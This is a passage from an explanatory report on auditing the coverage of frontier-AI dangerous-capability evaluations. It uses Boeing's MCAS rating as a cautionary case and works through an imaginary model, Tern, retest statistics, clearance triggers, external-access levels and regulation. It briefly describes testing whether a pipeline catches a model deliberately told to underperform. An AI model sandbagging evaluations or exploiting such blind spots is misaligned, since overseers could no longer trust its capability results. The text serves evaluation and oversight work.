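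The two analyses that Boeing skipped might have exposed these problems. An engineer who started with a faulty sensor could have traced its effects to the extra alarms, and a fault tree would have shown that one broken sensor was enough to activate MCAS. But the engineers might have reached the same rating if they had still assumed that pilots would respond in time. Boeing had based the rating on that assumption, and the rating meant it did not have to do the analyses most likely to lead someone to question the assumption.

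A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found a related weakness in the documents Boeing submitted for certification, which didn't evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). An assessor could have read a sound analysis of each part but found no analysis of how the parts worked together.

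The rating was one of several causes. The Indonesian investigators also found that the Lion Air plane's replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees, and that the previous crew left the stall warning out of their report. Better maintenance or a fuller report might have prevented that crash, even with the same design flaw.

The NTSB recommended that Boeing redo its 737 MAX assessments with all the alerts that might accompany a failure. It also recommended that the FAA develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and have manufacturers re-examine other aircraft whose assessments assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Boeing had used the same assumptions for all its models, so the mistake might not be limited to the 737 MAX.

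### Checks that need many cases and checks that need one

Examining cleared patients, counting interval cancers and sampling discarded documents all measure how often a process misses something, so they need many cases. If one cleared case in 100 is a mistake, a random check of ten cleared cases will usually find none. An AI developer that clears a few models a year would need another approach, or something more plentiful to sample, such as the test questions it skipped.

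The other checks work on a single case, so an auditor can use them without knowing how often similar assessments go wrong. The auditor can count the questions in each area of one candidate's exam, or search one program for a condition that the tests never showed to matter. The auditor can also ask which assumptions one aircraft's hazard rating depends on and whether anyone tested them.

The single-case checks need a list to check against, such as an exam plan, the conditions in a program or a set of written assumptions, so they can't reveal a danger that nobody put on the list. Follow-up sometimes reveals such a danger. For example, a cancer that appears a year after a normal mammogram counts as an interval cancer even if nobody knows why the screening missed it.

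## Auditing the coverage of an AI evaluation pipeline

An auditor can check an AI evaluation pipeline in both of these ways, by going through the criteria for a single model and by retesting models that the developer has already cleared. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Obtain the list of criteria.
2. Mark each criterion as tested, inferred or skipped.
3. Check the reason for every inference.
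4. Run the later stages on some cleared models.
5. Run the early stages on models known to have the capability.
6. Report what remains open.

### Going through the criteria

The auditor should draw up the list from the wording of the threshold and from the developer's threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how. If the auditor copies the list from the tests the developer ran, every pipeline will look complete.

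Anthropic found a gap in October 2024 by comparing its first year of testing with its own policy, a gap that the results alone would not have revealed. The policy called for a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in one domain Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of explicitly designing its evaluations to establish that buffer.

A policy can also require the developer to defend the list itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a comprehensive assessment had to include a compelling case that the company wasn't overlooking any threat model with a substantial amount of risk. But Anthropic didn't have to make that case if the preliminary assessment cleared the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report to explain how the company chooses which catastrophic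 risks to assess. One of the numbered claims about misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the threat modelling is sufficient. An auditor can challenge a claim like that by naming a missing threat.

New research can add criteria too. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops (reported in Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). If all of a developer's early tests use single prompts, the auditor should add long conversations to the list.

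Some criteria may have no threshold yet. Microsoft tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but is still working out how to evaluate them and how much risk to accept. Until it sets thresholds for these risks, an auditor can record Microsoft's test results but can't confirm that a model is below the threshold.

A criterion counts as tested if a completed stage produced a result on it, using a test that can detect the capability. It counts as inferred if the developer claims that a result on something else settles the question, and as skipped if there is neither a result nor an argument. If a model gets stuck partway through a test, the steps it never tried count as skipped, even though the developer ran the test.

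For each inference, the auditor asks whether every route to the harm needs the missing capability, and whether a person, a tool or another model could supply it. Anthropic's 2025 policy contains a fairly strong inference of this kind. Anthropic would rule out both of its thresholds for automating AI research if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails at those is unlikely to replace a researcher. Anthropic also promised to begin testing for the full threshold by the time its models could do such tasks, when the inference would no longer apply.

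Microsoft uses technical bottlenecks to rule out some scenarios early, so an auditor would want to see the reasoning for each one. Microsoft promises to document its assumptions and any concerns about a test's validity in the deeper assessment, but not in the initial screening, where a written reason would be most useful to someone checking an early clearance.

### A completed record

Suppose an auditor examines Tern, the imaginary model whose developer stopped testing after the benchmarks. The audit record adds the developer's reasons and the auditor's findings to the earlier table of criteria.

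| Criterion | Developer's mark | Developer's evidence or reason | Auditor's finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the relevant laboratory methods | Tested | 35% on protocol questions, with a cut-off of 50% | 41% with refusals removed and more tokens | Clear |
| Can troubleshoot an experiment from a written description | Tested | Score below the cut-off | A model known to be good at this also scored below the cut-off | Open |
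| Can improve a plan over a long exchange with an expert | Inferred | Tern knows too little to spot flaws | Tern found four of five flaws that experts had planted in a harmless plan | Inference wrong |
| Helps a novice more than a search engine does | Inferred | Tern is weak at troubleshooting and planning | The evidence doesn't support this reason | Open |
| A novice can turn Tern's advice into results at the bench | Skipped | None | No uplift trial | Open |
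| Can run biological design software | Inferred | Tern has no access to outside tools | True of the released version | Clear until Tern gets tools |
| Can interpret photographs of an experiment | Not listed | None | Tern accepts images | Open |

Tern's clearance no longer holds. The developer can run the missing tests or treat the threshold as reached and apply safeguards. The troubleshooting row needs a better test, because the existing one couldn't detect the ability in a model that had it.

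The record should also state the model version, token budget and tools used for each result, and whether the safeguards were on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) show why in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, using reports on models from 2024. Meta's public account of its CBRN tests on Llama 3.1 was one sentence saying it had detected no meaningful uplift, so readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. Google reported tests only of the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove the safeguards from some versions by fine-tuning them.

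Stopping early can also leave the safeguards untested. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests even if it has no dangerous capabilities, because the result helps show whether the same safeguards would work on a later, more dangerous model.

### What 20 clean retests show

Going through the criteria can reveal a bad inference, but it doesn't measure how often the pipeline clears models it shouldn't. For that, the developer has to run the later stages on cleared models. Suppose it does this for 20 models and finds no false clearances. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible rate is:

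1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The pipeline could still be wrong about as many as one in seven cleared models. To get this upper limit below 5%, the developer would need 59 clean retests. If one of the 20 retested models had been falsely cleared, the limit would rise to about 22%.

The 14% figure applies to future models that go through the same pipeline. For the 20 retested models, the retests show directly whether each was falsely cleared, as far as the later stages can be trusted. If the developer had cleared 40 models and retested a random 20, as many as four of the other 20 could still be false clearances.

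A low rate of false clearances doesn't prove that a pipeline detects dangerous models, since few of the models it evaluated may have been dangerous. Suppose a pipeline clears every model it evaluates. If two out of 100 models are dangerous, only 2% of its clearances are false, and a random retest of 20 has a 64% chance of including neither dangerous model, so an auditor could easily conclude that this useless pipeline was working well.

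That is why the procedure also runs the early stages on models known to have the capability. If the pipeline escalates all 20 of these models, it probably misses less than 14% of similar ones. The calculation is the same as before, but it now gives an upper bound on the share of dangerous models that the pipeline clears. Verification bias makes that share hard to estimate from flagged cases alone.

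The known models should be only slightly above the threshold. Almost any hacking test would flag OpenAI's Astra, so using Astra wouldn't show whether the test can detect a model that has only just become dangerous. A weaker model that the developer has fine-tuned on the relevant subject would be more informative. The staff who run the tests shouldn't know which model they have, or they may try harder than usual to get it to succeed. The developer can also instruct a capable model to underperform and check whether the pipeline detects this.

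### Finding more cases

Few developers have 20 recent models, let alone the money to put 20 through an uplift trial. Older models are the easiest to add, and retesting them with current tools also shows whether their clearances still hold. But they are usually weaker than new models, so a clean result is less informative about the models the developer is about to release.

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at various points during training, are more useful near a threshold. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints of a model that it eventually escalates. An expert test first finds the dangerous capability at the sixth checkpoint, but the screening benchmark doesn't flag it until the eighth. The benchmark would have wrongly cleared the sixth and seventh checkpoints for release. Microsoft already runs its screening during and after pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of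 data), after post-training and before deployment, so it could compare early and late tests in this way.

Checkpoints from one model are too similar to count as separate models. If 20 tests cover four models with five checkpoints each, and results within a model have a correlation of 0.5, the tests carry about as much information as seven independent ones. If there are no false clearances, the upper limit on the false-clearance rate is then about 36%, compared with 14% for 20 independent tests.

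The auditor can also sample criteria. Ten models with 12 inferred criteria each provide 120 inferences. If the auditor tests a random 60 and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5% per inference. But if each of a model's 12 inferences had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there would be a 46% chance of at least one mistake.

Even a low-budget audit should include criteria that are expensive to test. Checking only the inferences that a benchmark can test provides no evidence about those that need novices in a laboratory. The auditor should therefore sample each kind separately and report how many of each were tested. The auditor can also select suspicious cases, such as models just below a cut-off, but should not add them to the random sample used to estimate the error rate.

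### When a clearance lapses

Even a correct clearance applies only to a particular model version, with particular tools, at a particular time, so developers need triggers for retesting.

| Policy | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Six months since the last screening, or fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the base model's compute | Screening with general benchmarks |
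| Microsoft, February 2026 | A material change in the risk profile of a deployed model that has had a deeper assessment | Another deeper assessment |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements | Comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A new public model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Published analysis of that model |
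| Anthropic, July 2026 | An internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Published analysis within 30 days |

Microsoft's fine-tuning trigger is easy to check if the auditor knows how much compute went into the base model. For another company's model, that figure may be secret, in which case Microsoft uses a third of 10²⁵ operations as the trigger. Microsoft doesn't say whether several smaller fine-tuning runs count together. Four runs that each used a tenth of the original compute would add up to 40%, but none would reach the trigger alone.

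Microsoft decides whether to run another deeper assessment based on what changed, rather than how much computing power the change took. One example is letting users fine-tune the model, which might invalidate an earlier clearance even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Anthropic's former trigger used effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise means performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as it would with four times the training compute. Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment, so small improvements accumulated from one model to the next. Two threefold rises in a row would make a ninefold rise, and the second would trigger a new assessment.

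The six-month trigger covered better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. Anthropic set it in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their combined effect. The judgement that replaced both numbers can account for improvements that effective compute misses, but it gives outsiders no figure to check.

A new tool or technique can make a clearance obsolete long before six months have passed. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone greatly increased what the best models could do, so the developer should plan to re-test when elicitation improves as well as on a set date.

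The safety margin in the stopping rule can provide that trigger. Tern's margin for hacking leaves room for success rates to rise about sixfold. Whenever a better tool comes out, the developer can try it on a small set of similar but easier tasks, where Tern succeeds often enough to measure the improvement. If the success rate rises more than sixfold, the clearance lapses immediately. A smaller rise is less conclusive, because a tool may help more with difficult tasks than with easy ones.

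Each row of the audit record can have its own expiry date and a list of events that would end the clearance sooner. Tern's clearance for design software would end if the developer connected Tern to outside tools. A clearance that depends on a missing capability would end if a competitor released a model that could supply that capability.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider with only published documents can judge what a developer has promised to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of a group of companies, and the median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. It also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. But a framework's score doesn't show which tests the company ran on a particular model.

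Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for external evaluators. The last column of this table applies them to a coverage audit:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about internal evaluations | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including with checkpoints and versions without refusals or filters | Assertions about the tests and their results | Repeat early tests and try some skipped criteria |
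| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities of output tokens | Also detailed descriptions of methods | Check whether weak elicitation lowered the scores |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal workings | Also full reports and transcripts | Check the evidence behind each mark |

An assertion can provide very little evidence. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own results. This would help METR if both had tested the same capability, but not if neither had tested it.

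Charnock and colleagues also suggest that companies could disclose how much of the relevant distribution an evaluation set covers. That figure would come close to measuring coverage, but a single percentage, like an average score, can hide that a kind of task is missing.

Companies can give different levels of access to different things. A coverage auditor mostly needs documents, so a developer could share its full evaluation reports while letting the auditor use the model only through an ordinary interface. Charnock and colleagues think today's frontier companies could clearly provide AL2, but as of January 2026 they knew of no external evaluators who had tried white-box access, which means access to the model's internal workings, on a closed model.

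Evaluators also need time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but external evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 20 business days is only half the time Hong and colleagues' novices spent in the laboratory, so an outside auditor couldn't run a trial like theirs before release. If the model changes during a long evaluation, the auditor also has to check whether the results still apply to the released version.

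Reporting standards could make it easier to compare what different developers leave out. Charnock and colleagues point to AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, and to templates for describing internal evaluations without publishing dangerous details. Bowen and colleagues want developers to state publicly, at a minimum, whether a model crossed each performance threshold, and to give confidential results to government bodies. Neither approach would necessarily reveal a criterion the developer never considered, so a coverage report also needs to list every criterion, including those with no result.

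### Published reviews and embedded evaluators

Some outsiders now have much more access than a public report provides. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

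METR's disagreement is useful because it came from examining a step in the argument as well as the overall conclusion. An auditor who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing to dispute. However, the review came almost four months after the date of the models it discussed. It also covered only the section on automated research, so it couldn't show whether Anthropic had missed something in its biological evaluations.

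Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment in September 2026. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with other organisations.

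Embedded evaluators could check coverage while a developer is still deciding what to test. They might see a draft list of criteria or learn that the company had cancelled a trial, details that a finished report may omit. How much they discover will depend on what they ask to see and what the company allows. In November 2026, Kumari reported that much AI safety testing still took place inside the companies that develop the models.

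Anthropic's policy also requires its formal external reviewers to comment on the report's reasoning and redactions, and on whether it contains enough information to assess "the identified risks". To check completeness, a reviewer would also have to ask which risks Anthropic hadn't identified. Anthropic separately promises a third-party compliance review about once a year, but limits it to whether the company followed its main procedures. A developer can follow every procedure and still have a coverage gap if no procedure requires the missing test.

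### What the law adds

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to assess compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model. Officials could test a criterion the developer had skipped, but they would first have to realise it was missing.

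The Code of Practice adds more detail for developers that sign it, calling for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as requiring at least black-box access before release, which lets evaluators query the model but not inspect its internal workings. They also expect developers to provide relevant past evaluation results. They acknowledge that the Code's wording leaves room for disagreement.

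Under American state legislation such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's law on auditors, how well an audit checks coverage depends on what the auditor must compare the tests with. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework could approve a pipeline that never tested half of a threshold. To find that gap, the auditor needs a list of criteria that doesn't depend on the company's choice of tests.

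State rules may also not last. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden a lot of state law. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal framework with compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out compulsory tests under the proposal, and regulators could block a model if they considered its risks unacceptable. Developers don't yet have to follow these proposals.

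### Cost, confidentiality and independence

In the order that used the fewest resources, the earlier three-stage pipeline used an average of 49 units per model. Running the skipped stages on a random tenth of the cleared models would raise the average to about 66, almost entirely because of the uplift trials. Red-teaming a tenth of the models that the benchmarks cleared would add only 1.2 units to the average, so a developer who can't run many uplift trials can still check whether red-teaming would have found something.

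Audits also take up staff time, and long ones can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest following common standards to save time on negotiations and appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluators. The developer can also do much of the work after release, retesting older models without holding up a new one.

Companies have good reasons to keep some results confidential, since a report might contain dangerous biological information or reveal how to get around a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure document rooms and legal agreements. A list of criteria is usually less sensitive than the results. For example, disclosing that nobody has tested a model on industrial equipment doesn't explain how to attack a factory, though it may embarrass the developer.

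Redactions can still make an audit hard to check. After METR published its November 2026 findings on the pace of Anthropic's development, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the hidden information. Such disclosure lets readers see which findings they can't check themselves and must take on METR's word.

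An auditor's independence is harder to guarantee, because the company usually chooses the auditor and controls access. For formal reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and avoids those that depend entirely on work from AI developers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who may publish criticism if they don't disclose confidential information. METR's public disagreement over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that an evaluator with close access can remain candid, but a company could still decline to invite a critical auditor back. A regulator that assigned auditors, or guaranteed their access for several years, would make that harder.
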